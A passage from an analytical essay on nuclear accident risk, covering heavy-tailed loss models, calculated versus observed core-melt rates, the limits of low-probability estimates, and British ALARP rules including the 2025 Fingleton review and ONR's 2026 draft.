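Sornette's team suggested that the safety assessments had underestimated cascades, in which one failure leads to the next. In their model an accident starts with damage S₀. It continues to another step with probability β, and each step multiplies the damage by Λ. Reaching damage x takes n steps, where Λⁿ = x/S₀, and the chance of getting that far is βⁿ. Eliminating n gives a Pareto tail:

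P(X > x) = (S₀ / x)^μ, where μ = |ln β| / ln Λ

(The paper adds up the damage from every step, which leaves the exponent unchanged.)

The calculated losses fit the model best with β = 0.90 and Λ = 1.05, and the recorded losses with β = 0.95 and Λ = 1.10. These small differences produce very different exponents, about 2.2 for the calculated losses and 0.54 for the recorded ones. With the first exponent, an accident has a 1 in 21,000 chance of growing a hundredfold, and with the second, a 1 in 12 chance. The formula is so sensitive that rounding may explain why it gives 0.54 for the recorded losses when the direct estimate was 0.7.

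The model shows that a small error at each step can produce a huge error in the frequency of disasters. It is weaker evidence about how reactors fail, because damage that grew 10% at each step would take 48 steps to grow a hundredfold, and no plant has 48 successive barriers.

The team also found that accidents became rarer after Chernobyl while the shape of the tail hardly changed. If that is right, the industry got better at preventing accidents but not at keeping them from growing. However, Sornette and colleagues warned that Sovacool's data were not reliable enough to support policy recommendations.

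### Dragon kings

In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) extended the list to 174 events. They counted property damage, emergency response, clean-up, evacuation, lost output, fines and legal claims, and added $6 million for each death. Because records of small accidents are patchy, they analysed only losses above $20 million. By 2014 such accidents occurred at a rate of 0.002 to 0.003 per reactor per year, or about one a year worldwide.

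The sizes of the losses changed around 1980, soon after Three Mile Island. The median fell from $283 million to $77 million, but the tail went from thin to very heavy, with an exponent of about 0.55. The researchers thought better safety had suppressed medium-sized accidents but not extreme ones. They also thought plants had begun reporting more small accidents, which would lower the median without any improvement in safety. The 2012 paper had found no such change in the tail, so the evidence for it depends on which accidents are included.

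A "dragon king" is an event too large to belong to the same distribution as the smaller ones, perhaps because a different process takes over once an accident passes some threshold. The team looked for them on a logarithmic scale of the radioactivity each accident released. Most accidents scored below about 5 and fitted a Pareto tail, but four formed a cluster between 7 and 8: Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and the 1957 explosion at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union. A statistical test favoured a separate group (p = 0.04). The evidence from costs was weaker, with p-values of around 0.1.

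*Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) applied further tests and also concluded that the largest nuclear accidents are dragon kings. But Three Mile Island's place among the four is doubtful, which matters a great deal in such a small group. It scores 7.9, almost the same as Chernobyl's 8.0, although Sornette's team had described the release of radioactive gases and iodine at Three Mile Island as small.

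Whether dragon kings exist also affects the expected loss. If no accident can cost more than Fukushima, which the team put at $166 billion, the mean loss per accident is about $1.4 billion without dragon kings and $1.5 billion with them. If the ceiling is 100 times higher, the means are about $11 billion and $20 billion. (The paper's table has the labels of the two models the wrong way round, as its own formula shows.)

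Even these figures would not necessarily make nuclear power expensive. At one accident a year among 388 reactors, a mean loss of $20 billion comes to about $53 million per reactor a year. A large reactor generating 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year could cover that for about half a cent per kilowatt-hour. The ceiling could therefore raise the amount worth spending on safety more than tenfold and still not be a reason to close the plant.

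### How far the estimates can be trusted

In the 2017 journal version of the study, published under the same title, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette estimated that Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events combined. The University of Sussex put the cost of the two accidents at $425 billion. If Fukushima still accounted for $166 billion, the estimate for Chernobyl had risen from $32 billion to about $259 billion. The increase came from different choices about which losses to count and how to price them.

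The team also changed its forecast. In 2015 it gave a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. In 2017 it lengthened that period to 60 to 150 years. The 2015 headline figure came from the most pessimistic of several models, whose estimates of the yearly chance ranged from 0.5% to 1.3%.

The third costliest event in the 2015 list, at $15.5 billion, was a 1995 coolant leak at Monju, a prototype reactor in Tsuruga, Japan. The leak injured no one, but the reactor hardly ran again. Owners have good reason to prevent the loss of an expensive plant, but we can learn little from such an accident about the largest possible loss to people outside the plant.

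The list also mixes different kinds of sites. Only six of its 15 costliest events happened at commercial power reactors. Five were at Sellafield, a British site that reprocesses nuclear fuel, and one was at Rocky Flats, an American weapons plant. In *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2016), Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette acknowledged that their results mostly describe older reactors and do not account for improvements since Fukushima. They included fuel plants and waste sites because those are part of the cost of nuclear power. Including them is reasonable for a national energy policy, but not for deciding how much one new reactor should spend on safety.

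Missing data could make the tail look heavier than it is. In *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, Rose and Sweeting (2018) found 54 US accidents in Sovacool's earlier list, compared with about 15 expected from the rate in other countries. American plants may have had more accidents, or other countries may have reported fewer of theirs. If small accidents go unreported and disasters don't, disasters make up too large a share of the sample. The $20 million threshold reduces this problem but may not remove it.

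It is less certain that the mean loss is infinite than that the largest accidents dominate total losses. When Wheatley's team fitted all years together, the exponent for losses above $800 million was 0.87, with a standard error of 0.16, so it could be above 1, which would make the mean finite. A lognormal distribution, which has a finite mean, fitted about as well. The team preferred the later data because of the change around 1980, but that left only 59 accidents. Under any of these models, the costliest few accidents dominate. In the 2016 list, the ten costliest of 216 events made up about 94% of the total cost.

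### Calculated and observed core melts

Core melts are easier to count than costs, but researchers disagree about which ones to include. Rose and Sweeting found four at power stations up to the end of 2011: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima and a 1967 accident near Dumfries in Scotland. They counted Fukushima's three meltdowns as one accident because a single tsunami caused them, and they left out military and experimental reactors. Four accidents in 14,766 reactor-years is a rate of 1 in 3,700 a year for each reactor, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 in 1,442 to 1 in 13,548. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (2018), Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues left out Dumfries, counted Fukushima as three accidents and got a rate of 1 in 3,000.

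Most calculated rates are lower. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study gave 1 in 20,000. Later figures typically range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, and a new Finnish reactor has a calculated rate of 1 in 500,000. For three of these rates, the grid below shows how surprising the record would be if that rate were the true average. It assumes 15,000 reactor-years and counts only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, each as one accident.

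| Average yearly rate per reactor | Accidents expected in 15,000 reactor-years | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 | 19% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.75 | 4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.15 | 0.05% |

The average risk per reactor in the past was almost certainly higher than 1 in 100,000 a year, and an average of 1 in 10,000 is quite possible.

The accident record cannot show that the calculation for a particular reactor is wrong. Suppose the calculated melt rate for every reactor is 1 in 100,000 per year, which is correct for 19 reactors in 20, but the other one has a true rate of 1 in 500. The fleet average is then about 1 in 9,000. Many assessments also cover only failures that start inside the plant, so their figures can be correct for those failures and still leave out accidents caused by earthquakes.

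After Three Mile Island, operators introduced full simulators of their own control rooms and new emergency instructions, so accident rates from the 1970s should not be applied unchanged to today's plants. But owners can't claim the full benefit of an improvement just because they have made it, and it would be absurd to wait for enough meltdowns to measure the benefit.

### Learning from near misses

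Precursor analysis gets more information from the record by counting near misses. An analyst takes a real event in which some safeguards failed and uses a probabilistic safety assessment to calculate the chance that the rest would have failed too. Suppose a plant loses grid power and all but one of its generators. If the last one had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and its failure would have melted the core, the event counts as a hundredth of a core melt. Adding up these fractions and dividing by the years of operation gives an estimate of the core damage frequency.

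Wheatley and colleagues used this method in a 2018 paper and found that the American rate fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island. The estimated rate for recent American reactors was below 1 in 10,000 a year and perhaps as low as 1 in 100,000, close to their calculated rates. The rate for Eastern Europe was about 1 in 2,000 even without Chernobyl, though they thought it had probably improved since. These results suggest that older and less protected plants account for part of the gap between calculated and observed rates.

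Near misses are only a partly independent check, because the analyst still needs a model for the failures that didn't happen. If the model treats two generators as independent when they share a basement, it will also underestimate how close the near miss came to an accident. Wheatley's team reported that the US regulator's models did not capture 30% of the significant near misses between 2000 and 2010.

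Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette (2021), in *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models*, tried to make the comparison fairer by building one simplified model for each of the two main reactor types. They included causes that can disable different safety systems at once, such as poor procedures or a weak safety culture, which most assessments leave out. Sornette and Ayoub (2022), in *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, applied such models to a large database of near misses and attributed 95% of the risk to causes outside the plant's own systems. They calculated that designs addressing those causes could cut Fukushima-scale accidents to about one every 300 years across the world's reactors.

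Another possible error concerns timing. Assessments usually multiply the rate of dangerous events by the share of time that the safeguards are out of action. Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?*, pointed out that this is correct only if dangerous events are no more likely when the safeguards are down. Otherwise there is a second term, the covariance between the two:

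core damage frequency = (average event rate × average unavailability) + covariance

Suppose dangerous events happen once in ten years on average and the safeguards are down 1% of the time. Multiplying the two gives one core melt in 1,000 years. If the events are ten times as likely while the safeguards are down, perhaps because maintenance causes both, the true rate is about one in 109 years. Wortman's team concluded that calculated frequencies are too low and that regulators should stop using them. But multiplication overstates the risk if the events are less likely while the safeguards are down, for example because operators take pumps out of service only when the grid is stable and the weather calm. A regulator could control when maintenance happens and still use the calculation to compare designs.

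Recent estimates still disagree. Zio (2024), in *Risk-Informing Nuclear Reactor Safety*, used data from actual severe events to estimate the chance of core damage after a loss of power and cooling. The result was 2 to 200 times higher than the figures in recent licence applications. A twofold difference would be within the usual uncertainty, but at 200 times, a risk of 1 in 500,000 would become 1 in 2,500.

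### When the calculation itself may be wrong

There is a more general reason to distrust very small probabilities. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argued that a risk report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the report's argument is sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. In their example, a report puts the risk at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the total is just over one in a million. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

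An argument about risk may be flawed in its theory, its model or its arithmetic. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, scientists expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the underlying physics, but their model ignored the contribution of lithium-7. By one estimate, if all journals scrutinized papers as closely as the best journals do, they would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, which gives a rough idea of how often published arguments fail.

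For a reactor, take the Finnish design's calculated melt rate of 1 in 500,000 a year. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the assessment has missed something serious, and that the true rate would then be the historical average of 1 in 3,700. The total is

0.95 × 0.000002 + 0.05 × 0.00027 = 0.0000154

or about 1 in 65,000, nearly eight times the calculated rate. For an accident costing £135 billion, as Fukushima did, this raises the expected loss from £270,000 to about £2.1 million a year. For an older reactor with a calculated rate of 1 in 10,000, the same correction would add less than 10%.

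Halving the Finnish reactor's calculated rate would reduce the total risk by only about 6%. An independent review that cut the chance of a serious oversight in the assessment from 5% to 1% would reduce it by about 70%. A safeguard that worked in four out of five of the accidents the assessment had overlooked would reduce it by about as much. This is a reason to spend on independent checks and different kinds of equipment rather than on refining the same calculation further.

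One objection is that a flaw in an assessment could mean the true risk is lower than calculated, as well as higher. Ord and colleagues replied that when the calculated risk is close to zero, almost any other value is higher. The weak point in their argument is the choice of numbers. A "flaw" can be anything from a rounding error to leaving out tsunamis, and most flaws change the result very little. Retractions in medical journals are also a poor guide to errors in reactor assessments, which regulators review for years. For reactors, though, the historical rate of core melts is a reasonable starting point for estimating the risk when an assessment fails, whereas physicists assessing a new kind of experiment have no similar record.

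### Expected deaths from extreme risks

Before Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York opened a particle collider in 2000, some people worried that it might create "strangelets", hypothetical particles that could convert the Earth into a different kind of matter. One group of physicists calculated that the chance was below 1 in 50 million over ten years and called this a safe limit. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the physicist Adrian Kent argued that this limit could not be reassuring by itself. Multiplying it by a world population of 6 billion gives 120 expected deaths, and Kent argued that no government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. The figure was only an upper limit, and the true risk may well have been zero.

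The argument assumes that killing N people is at least N times as bad as killing one, and that society does not prefer a gamble to a certain loss equal to the gamble's average loss. If both assumptions hold, a catastrophe should be weighted by at least its expected number of deaths. Someone who thinks large disasters are especially bad would give it more weight.

Kent also proposed a limit on the risk of human extinction, based on British guidance on radioactive waste, which aimed to keep the yearly chance of an event that might kill about five people below one in a million. For an event that would kill everyone, the same number of expected deaths gives a limit of about 1 in 1,000 trillion a year. But the result depends heavily on the starting rule. HSE's limit for a major industrial site, 50 deaths at a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year, allows at least 0.01 expected deaths a year. The same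 calculation then gives a limit of about 1 in 600 billion a year, more than 1,000 times as lenient. Official limits are too inconsistent to yield a single acceptable risk of extinction.

Critics also objected that Kent had ignored the experiment's benefits. Kent replied that the comparison with 120 certain deaths already accounts for them, because people who would reject the experiment if it were certain to kill 120 people know what it might discover.

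The same method gives a surprisingly small figure for a reactor. According to Sornette's team, the worst accidents in the older safety studies caused about 100,000 later cancer deaths, with a yearly chance of 1 in 100 million or less for each reactor. That is at most 0.001 expected deaths a year, and preventing them is worth £2,000 a year if each death is valued at £2 million. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the true frequency is 1 in 10,000 a year, the figure rises elevenfold to £22,000. Deaths in the worst imaginable accident therefore justify little extra spending unless the calculated frequency is wrong by far more than this example assumes, or the deaths deserve much more weight because they happen together. Lost land and property matter more, as they did at Fukushima.

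### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that some risks could make the expected benefit of protection infinite, a result that became known as the "dismal theorem". He was writing about climate change, but the mathematics is general. The argument starts from the common assumption that money matters more to people as they get poorer. In a standard version, an extra pound is worth 1/C² to someone with consumption C. An extra pound is then worth 100 times as much if a disaster cuts consumption to a tenth of its previous level, and 10,000 times as much if it cuts consumption to a hundredth.

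The expected value of an extra pound then depends on how quickly worse disasters become less likely. If each further tenfold fall in consumption is less than 100 times rarer than the last, the expected value is infinite, as the expected loss is for a Pareto tail with an exponent below 1. Weitzman argued that the tail would be this heavy because we have to estimate the spread of possible outcomes from limited data. Uncertainty about the spread leaves so much probability on extreme outcomes that society should apparently give up almost everything to guard against them.

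William Nordhaus, another economist, replied that the infinity comes from assuming that the harm to people grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Anyone who believed this would spend almost any amount to remove the smallest chance of total ruin, and nobody behaves that way. If the harm has a limit, or if consumption cannot fall below some minimum, the expected benefit is finite. Weitzman had recognised that such a limit would remove the infinity, but thought the answer would then depend on where the limit was set.

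A reactor accident cannot bring world consumption anywhere near zero. Even one that cost 100 times as much as Fukushima would destroy about 15% of the world's annual output. The danger is greater for a small country. Slovenia, which has a reactor, produces about $70 billion a year, so a Fukushima-sized bill would exceed two years of its output. Even so, if Slovenia paid the bill by giving up a tenth of its consumption for about 23 years, the loss under Weitzman's kind of calculation would be only 11% worse than its cost in money. If it had to give up half its consumption, the loss would be twice its cost in money. Spreading the cost through borrowing, insurance or foreign aid could therefore remove most of the reason to give a financial catastrophe more weight than its expected loss.

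## British nuclear limits and the 2026 reform

British regulators are stricter about large accidents at nuclear sites than at other industrial sites. Their limit for an accident with 100 or more deaths allows a tenth of the expected deaths that HSE thought just tolerable at a chemical works. An operator close to the limit may also have to spend up to ten times what a safety measure is worth. In November 2025 a government review blamed this system for making nuclear power needlessly expensive, but the review's clearest evidence concerned small routine doses of radiation. The regulator's proposed changes mainly relax the levels for small doses and leave the limits on catastrophes unchanged.

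### From a coal mine to a reactor

The rule that safety spending may have to exceed its benefit comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). Edwards, a miner, died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. The law required mine owners to keep roadways secure as far as was "reasonably practicable", and the Coal Board argued that it could not prop every roadway in every mine. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument because some roadways are more likely to collapse than others, and the Board had not weighed the risk in this one against the cost of propping it.

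Lord Justice Asquith's test weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble of removing it. An owner could leave the risk in place only by proving a "gross disproportion" between the two. Parliament used "so far as is reasonably practicable" again in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which covers almost every employer in Great Britain. The Act does not mention gross disproportion, but regulators applied Asquith's test to it.

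Asquith gave no number. HSE's guidance on cost-benefit analysis cites factors from the 1980s Sizewell B inquiry of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. HSE's 1992 and 2001 documents, which grew out of the same inquiry, then set upper and lower limits on the range of risk where the weighing applies.

In nuclear practice, the disproportion factor now depends on where a plant's risk lies between the two boundaries. Fingleton (2025), in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, reports a factor of 10 at the upper boundary and 1 at the lower, so an operator at the lower boundary has to buy a safety measure only if it is worth its cost.

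### Basic safety levels and objectives

ONR turned HSE's framework into nine sets of numbers for its inspectors. Each set has a basic safety level, which marks the top of the tolerable region, and a basic safety objective, which marks the bottom. Some of the numbers are radiation doses and others are accident frequencies.

ONR expects every new plant to meet the basic safety levels. An existing plant that fails to meet one may keep running only if its operator has no reasonably practicable way to improve it soon and has a clear plan to improve it later. Once a plant's risk is below the basic safety objective, inspectors stop pressing for further reductions, although the operator's legal duty to reduce risk continues.

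Two of the basic safety levels are also legal limits: 20 millisieverts (mSv) of radiation a year for workers and 1 mSv for the public. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 mSv a year, nearly all of it from natural sources and medical procedures.

To convert a dose into a risk of death, regulators use the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that even the smallest dose carries some risk and that twice the dose carries twice the risk. It puts the chance of a fatal cancer at 5% per sievert (1,000 mSv). HSE regards a risk of death of 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable, and the matching dose is

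0.000001 / 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 mSv a year

ONR made 0.02 mSv a year the basic safety objective for people living near a nuclear site. One transatlantic flight gives a passenger about four times as much. In Cornwall, where the ground releases more radon gas, the average person receives 8.3 mSv a year, more than 400 times the objective.

Eliminating a 0.02 mSv dose would be worth £2 a year per person, because the dose carries a 1 in a million chance of a death valued at £2 million. If 10,000 neighbours each received that dose, an operator could justify spending only £20,000 a year to eliminate it.

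Fingleton complains that in practice the objectives have become targets. Operators design their plants to meet them, and ONR has described them as reflecting "modern standards and expectations", although defenders say they only tell inspectors when to stop seeking further improvements. In 2006 the regulator lowered several dose objectives because average doses in the industry had fallen, even though its estimates of the danger had barely changed. If every improvement leads to a stricter objective, safety spending could continue indefinitely.

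The limits on one person's dose from an accident follow expected value closely. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)*, a draft issued for consultation in July 2026, sets the following basic safety levels for people outside a site.

| Dose from the accident | Highest yearly frequency |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 mSv | 1 in 10 |
| 10 to 100 mSv | 1 in 100 |
| 100 to 1,000 mSv | 1 in 1,000 |
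| More than 1,000 mSv | 1 in 10,000 |

An accident that gives ten times the dose must be a tenth as frequent, so any special strictness about catastrophes has to come from the separate limit on accidents that kill many people.

### How strict is the limit on large accidents?

For accidents that kill 100 or more people, the basic safety level for the whole site is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the objective is 1 in 10 million. HSE's 2001 benchmark for other major industrial sites was 1 in 5,000 a year for accidents that kill 50 or more. The simplest way to compare these limits is to use the smallest accident each one covers.

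| | Other major industrial sites | Nuclear sites |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the accident | 50 | 100 |
| Highest tolerable yearly frequency | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected deaths at that frequency | 0.01 a year | 0.001 a year |

The nuclear limit allows accidents only a twentieth as often. It applies to accidents with twice as many deaths, so it is ten times stricter in expected deaths.

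An aversion to large death tolls can hardly explain the difference, because 50 and 100 deaths are too close. An accident with 100 deaths would have to be 20 times as bad as one with 50 to justify a limit of one twentieth the frequency. If harm grew that fast, it would rise with the number of deaths to the power of about 4.3, and an accident with 1,000 deaths would be about 20,000 times as bad as one with 100. If the stricter limit is justified, the reason must be something about nuclear accidents other than the number of deaths.

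The gap is wider once late cancers are taken into account. The nuclear limit covers deaths that are "immediate or eventual", whereas HSE's benchmark concerned people killed in a single event, such as an explosion or a toxic cloud. A radiation cancer takes fewer years of life than a sudden death, so the nuclear limit allows about a twenty-third of the expected loss of life-years that HSE's benchmark allows. With HSE's double weight for cancer, the fraction is about a twelfth.

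Counting late cancers also means including accidents whose victims could not be identified. If a million people each receive 2 mSv, the no-threshold model predicts 1,000,000 × 0.002 × 0.05 = 100 deaths. Those people receive more than 2 mSv in an ordinary year, and roughly a quarter of a million of them will die of cancer anyway, so no study could detect the extra 100 deaths. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose system uses the model, cautions against adding up very small doses to predict deaths.

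Damage to land and property is a better justification. Valued at £2 million each, 50 deaths come to £100 million. A chemical accident can also destroy a lot of property. The 2005 explosion at the Buncefield oil depot near London killed nobody but cost about £1 billion. An accident that did both kinds of harm would cost £1.1 billion, which is an expected loss of £220,000 a year if the chance of it is 1 in 5,000 a year. A reactor accident with a chance of 1 in 100,000 a year has the same expected loss if it costs £22 billion, about a sixth of what Fukushima cost.

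Expected value could therefore justify a nuclear limit at least as strict as the present one. But a limit based on deaths is a poor way to control damage to land. It would exclude an accident that forced everyone in a county to leave and caused 90 fatal cancers, but include one that gave a million people 2 mSv each, even if nobody had to move.

ONR's draft covers contamination in a separate principle. Operators should show that they have "practically eliminated" any sequence of failures leading to a large release, defined as one after which the authorities could not limit protective measures in area or time. To do this, they must show that the sequence is physically impossible or, with a high degree of confidence, extremely unlikely. The principle includes no numerical limit, unlike Japan's interim goal for caesium.

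### A worked ALARP decision

Suppose an operator could install a cooling system that would cut the frequency of a severe accident from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million a year. The reactor will run for 60 years. The accident would kill 1,000 people and cause £50 billion of other damage.

The deaths are valued at £2 billion, so the accident costs £52 billion in all. The system lowers the accident's yearly probability by 0.000009, which makes the benefit £468,000 a year, or about £28 million over 60 years. At a disproportion factor of 1, the operator has to install the system if it costs up to £28 million. At a factor of 10, the operator has to install it if it costs up to about £280 million.

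Appraisals usually give less weight to benefits in the distant future than to benefits today. British government appraisals generally discount by 3.5% a year, and the rate falls slightly after 30 years. They use a lower rate, starting at 1.5%, for effects on health and life. At a constant 3.5%, a pound of benefit in the sixtieth year counts as 13p. The following grid shows the most the operator would have to pay today.

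| What the analyst counts | Factor of 1 | Factor of 3 | Factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths only, no discounting | £1.1 million | £3.2 million | £10.8 million |
| All harm, no discounting | £28 million | £84 million | £281 million |
| All harm, discounted at 1.5% | £18 million | £55 million | £184 million |
| All harm, discounted at 3.5% | £12 million | £35 million | £117 million |

If the system costs £100 million and the analyst counts all the harm, a factor of 10 makes it compulsory at any of these discount rates, but a factor of 3 does not. If the analyst counts only deaths, even a factor of 10 gives a ceiling of just £10.8 million. That is less than the £28 million justified by expected value alone when all the harm is counted, so a high disproportion factor does not make up for leaving out the contaminated land. HSE's guidance allows analysts to include evacuation and decontamination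 where appropriate, and for a reactor these account for most of the gap between the two estimates.

The system's value also depends on the plant's remaining life. At a station with ten years left, the same system would be worth less than £5 million before any disproportion factor. An inspector can reasonably demand it in a new design and not ask for it at an old station, even though the old station's neighbours face the same yearly risk until it closes.

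It is also unclear which factor should apply, because the system moves the plant halfway from the upper boundary to the lower one. If the factor fell steadily on a logarithmic scale, from 10 at a frequency of 1 in 100,000 to 1 at 1 in 10 million, it would average about 7 over this reduction, and the ceiling without discounting would be about £200 million.

### Does anything justify a factor of 10?

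The cooling system prevents 0.54 expected deaths over 60 years, along with £27 million of other expected damage. An operator that paid the full £280 million would spend about £250 million more than the benefit. The same £250 million, spent on measures that prevent one death for each £2 million, would prevent about 125. (The comparison is a little unfair to the rule, because money that a nuclear operator saves goes to its owners or customers and not to road safety.)

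One defence of the high factor is that the calculated accident frequency may be too low. Multiplying the benefit by 10 has the same effect as assuming that accidents are ten times as frequent as calculated. But hidden flaws matter most when the calculated rate is very low, so a factor meant to allow for them should rise as the calculated risk falls, whereas British practice lowers it.

Fairness to individuals explains the pattern better. Someone who faces a high risk for other people's benefit, as Edwards did, has a strong claim to protection even when it costs more than an average calculation would support. But fairness does not explain a high factor for a rare accident that affects a large population. If the 1,000 deaths fall among a million people and the accident has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year, each person's yearly risk of dying in it is 1 in 100 million, a hundredth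 of the level that HSE calls broadly acceptable.

The remaining arguments are that the calculation omits some harm and that many deaths at once are worse than the same number in separate events. Either could justify some extra spending, but neither explains why the figure should be 10.

ONR partly allows for doubtful calculations in other ways. Where the hazard is high or the risk uncertain, its inspectors may focus on what could go wrong rather than on the calculated frequency. When the estimated risk reaches the lower boundary, they stop pressing for further safety improvements only if the estimate is credible.

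### What the 2025 review found wrong

Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced a taskforce on nuclear regulation in February 2025. John Fingleton, an economist who used to run the Office of Fair Trading, led it. In its final report, the taskforce made 47 recommendations and called Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects. Fingleton argued that, in applying the rule that risks be "as low as reasonably practicable", operators and inspectors had come to concentrate on "as low as" and to neglect "reasonably practicable".

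Two of the examples come from the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, a design that Hitachi-GE submitted for British approval. Its spent fuel pool is on the operating deck, as is normal for boiling-water reactors. Some ONR inspectors objected because Sizewell B, a different kind of reactor, had a 30 cm limit on lifting, which they treated as established good practice. Possible remedies included a second lifting system, a redesigned building and a ramp that needed a structure 230 m long. Some of these would have increased the risk. ONR eventually accepted the original design after a long and expensive argument.

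The designers also added high-efficiency filters to the ventilation of two parts of the plant. According to Fingleton, this expensive change cut the dose by one ten-thousandth of the legal limit. If that means 0.0001 mSv a year for someone living nearby, it lowers that person's yearly risk of death by 5 in a billion, which is worth 1p. Even if 100,000 people benefited equally, the filters would be worth £1,000 a year, or £60,000 over 60 years. A factor of 10 would raise that to £600,000.

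The gross disproportion test would also have let the designers refuse the expensive filter, but nobody relied on it, so the example does not show that the test is wrong. Fingleton reports that operators routinely calculate accident frequencies but seldom compare a measure's benefit with its cost. They often find it easier to add equipment than to argue with an inspector, and some newcomers to Britain fear that arguing will damage their reputation. The Atomic Weapons Establishment did argue, and saved about £94 million and nine months by agreeing more proportionate earthquake protection for a new building.

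Fingleton does not give the cost of the filters or cite the evidence behind the case studies, partly so that people in the industry could speak openly. A few examples also can't show how often inspectors make bad decisions. But ONR itself has acknowledged that industry or regulators have sometimes interpreted "reasonably practicable" in a way that led to disproportionate results.

### Recommendations 6 to 8

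Recommendation 6 would make the government, not ONR, define which nuclear risks are tolerable. Fingleton argues that the decision depends on how society values the benefits of nuclear power, which inspectors cannot take into account when they judge a single safety measure. One reactor at Hinkley Point C, the station under construction in Somerset, should produce about 12 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, which would avoid 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions if it replaced gas. At £100 a tonne, a month's delay would cost £40 million in extra emissions, more than the £28 million benefit of the cooling system in the worked example. The argument weakens as Britain burns less gas, because a late reactor then displaces less of it.

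The government would also direct regulators to treat any risk at or below the broadly acceptable level as low enough, unless they had "strong and compelling reasons" not to. This makes sense for routine doses, which operators can measure, but it is riskier for catastrophes. If an operator calculated that an accident with 100 deaths had a frequency below 1 in 10 million a year, the direction would discourage an inspector from asking for further safety measures. No record of past accidents can confirm such a figure, and one overlooked common cause of failure could make it wrong by a factor of hundreds.

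Recommendation 7 is that regulators review all their numerical targets and align them with international levels. Many Canadian and Japanese operators, for example, plan for a public dose of 0.1 to 0.3 mSv a year, which is 5 to 15 times ONR's objective.

Recommendation 8 would replace gross disproportion with a test of proportionality. Fingleton found the case law inconsistent. The test in early judgments was only whether the cost of a precaution was disproportionate to the risk, but some later judgments required gross disproportion. In 2011 the Supreme Court decided *Baker v Quantum Clothing*, a case about knitting-factory workers whose hearing was damaged by noise. Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk* cites Lord Mance's remark in that case that the gross disproportion test was "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. He thought an employer had only to show that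 it had done all that was reasonably practicable. Lawyers disagree about whether the remark binds other courts.

Under the proposed test, a decision-maker would consider the nature and likelihood of the hazard, the degree of harm, the number of people it could affect, and the cost, time and difficulty of the measure. They would also consider official guidance and whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity. If "proportionate" means a factor of 1, the £100 million cooling system would no longer be compulsory. But because the test includes the number of people at risk, a regulator could still give a large accident extra weight, though the recommendation does not specify how much.

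### The government's response and ONR's draft

The government accepted all 47 recommendations in principle, but not every detail. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026) promises to define "grossly disproportionate" in law, whereas Fingleton had wanted to drop the term. The effect depends on the definition. If the new law capped the factor at 3, the spending ceiling for the cooling system would fall from £280 million to £84 million. If it wrote present practice into law, the only change would be that operators could be more certain of what is required of them.

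The government also kept the no-threshold model, the legal dose limits and HSE's framework, but objected to how the nuclear industry applies the framework. It promised an independent expert panel to define the key terms for nuclear sites by June 2026, and did not immediately issue a direction that risks below the broadly acceptable level are low enough. Ministers told the UK Parliament that their clarification of the law would not reduce protection for workers or the public.

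In July, ONR (2026) proposed to rename its basic safety objectives "regulatory focus levels" and its numerical targets "risk indicators", so that operators would stop treating them as goals. It also proposed to raise four of the levels.

| Yearly dose, or dose from a fault | 2014 level | Draft 2026 level |
|---|---|---|
| Routine dose to site staff who do not work with radiation | 0.1 mSv | 0.5 mSv |
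| Routine dose to a person off the site | 0.02 mSv | 0.1 mSv |
| Fault that the design must withstand, person on the site | 0.1 mSv | 0.5 mSv |
| Fault that the design must withstand, person off the site | 0.01 mSv | 0.1 mSv |

The routine levels rise fivefold. Only the level for the off-site effects of design faults rises tenfold.

The new public level no longer matches HSE's definition of a broadly acceptable risk. On the no-threshold model, 0.1 mSv a year carries a risk of death of 1 in 200,000, five times HSE's 1 in a million. Yet ONR still puts the boundary at 1 in a million and says the regulatory focus level marks it. ONR based the new level on the doses people around nuclear sites might receive, how accurately instruments can measure them, and the legal duty to restrict exposure.

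The inconsistency matters little in practice. A dose of 0.1 mSv does £10 of expected harm a year to the person who receives it, so an inspector who seeks no reductions below that level gives up little safety benefit. The change could save much more than that if it prevents designs like the filtered ventilation. ONR would still have to explain why it considers a risk of 1 in a million a year broadly acceptable elsewhere but accepts five times that risk from routine radiation.

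For the worst accidents, those causing 100 or more deaths including late cancers, the draft keeps the frequencies of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year. ONR could still revise them, because it intends to update the risk framework once it has the expert panel's findings.

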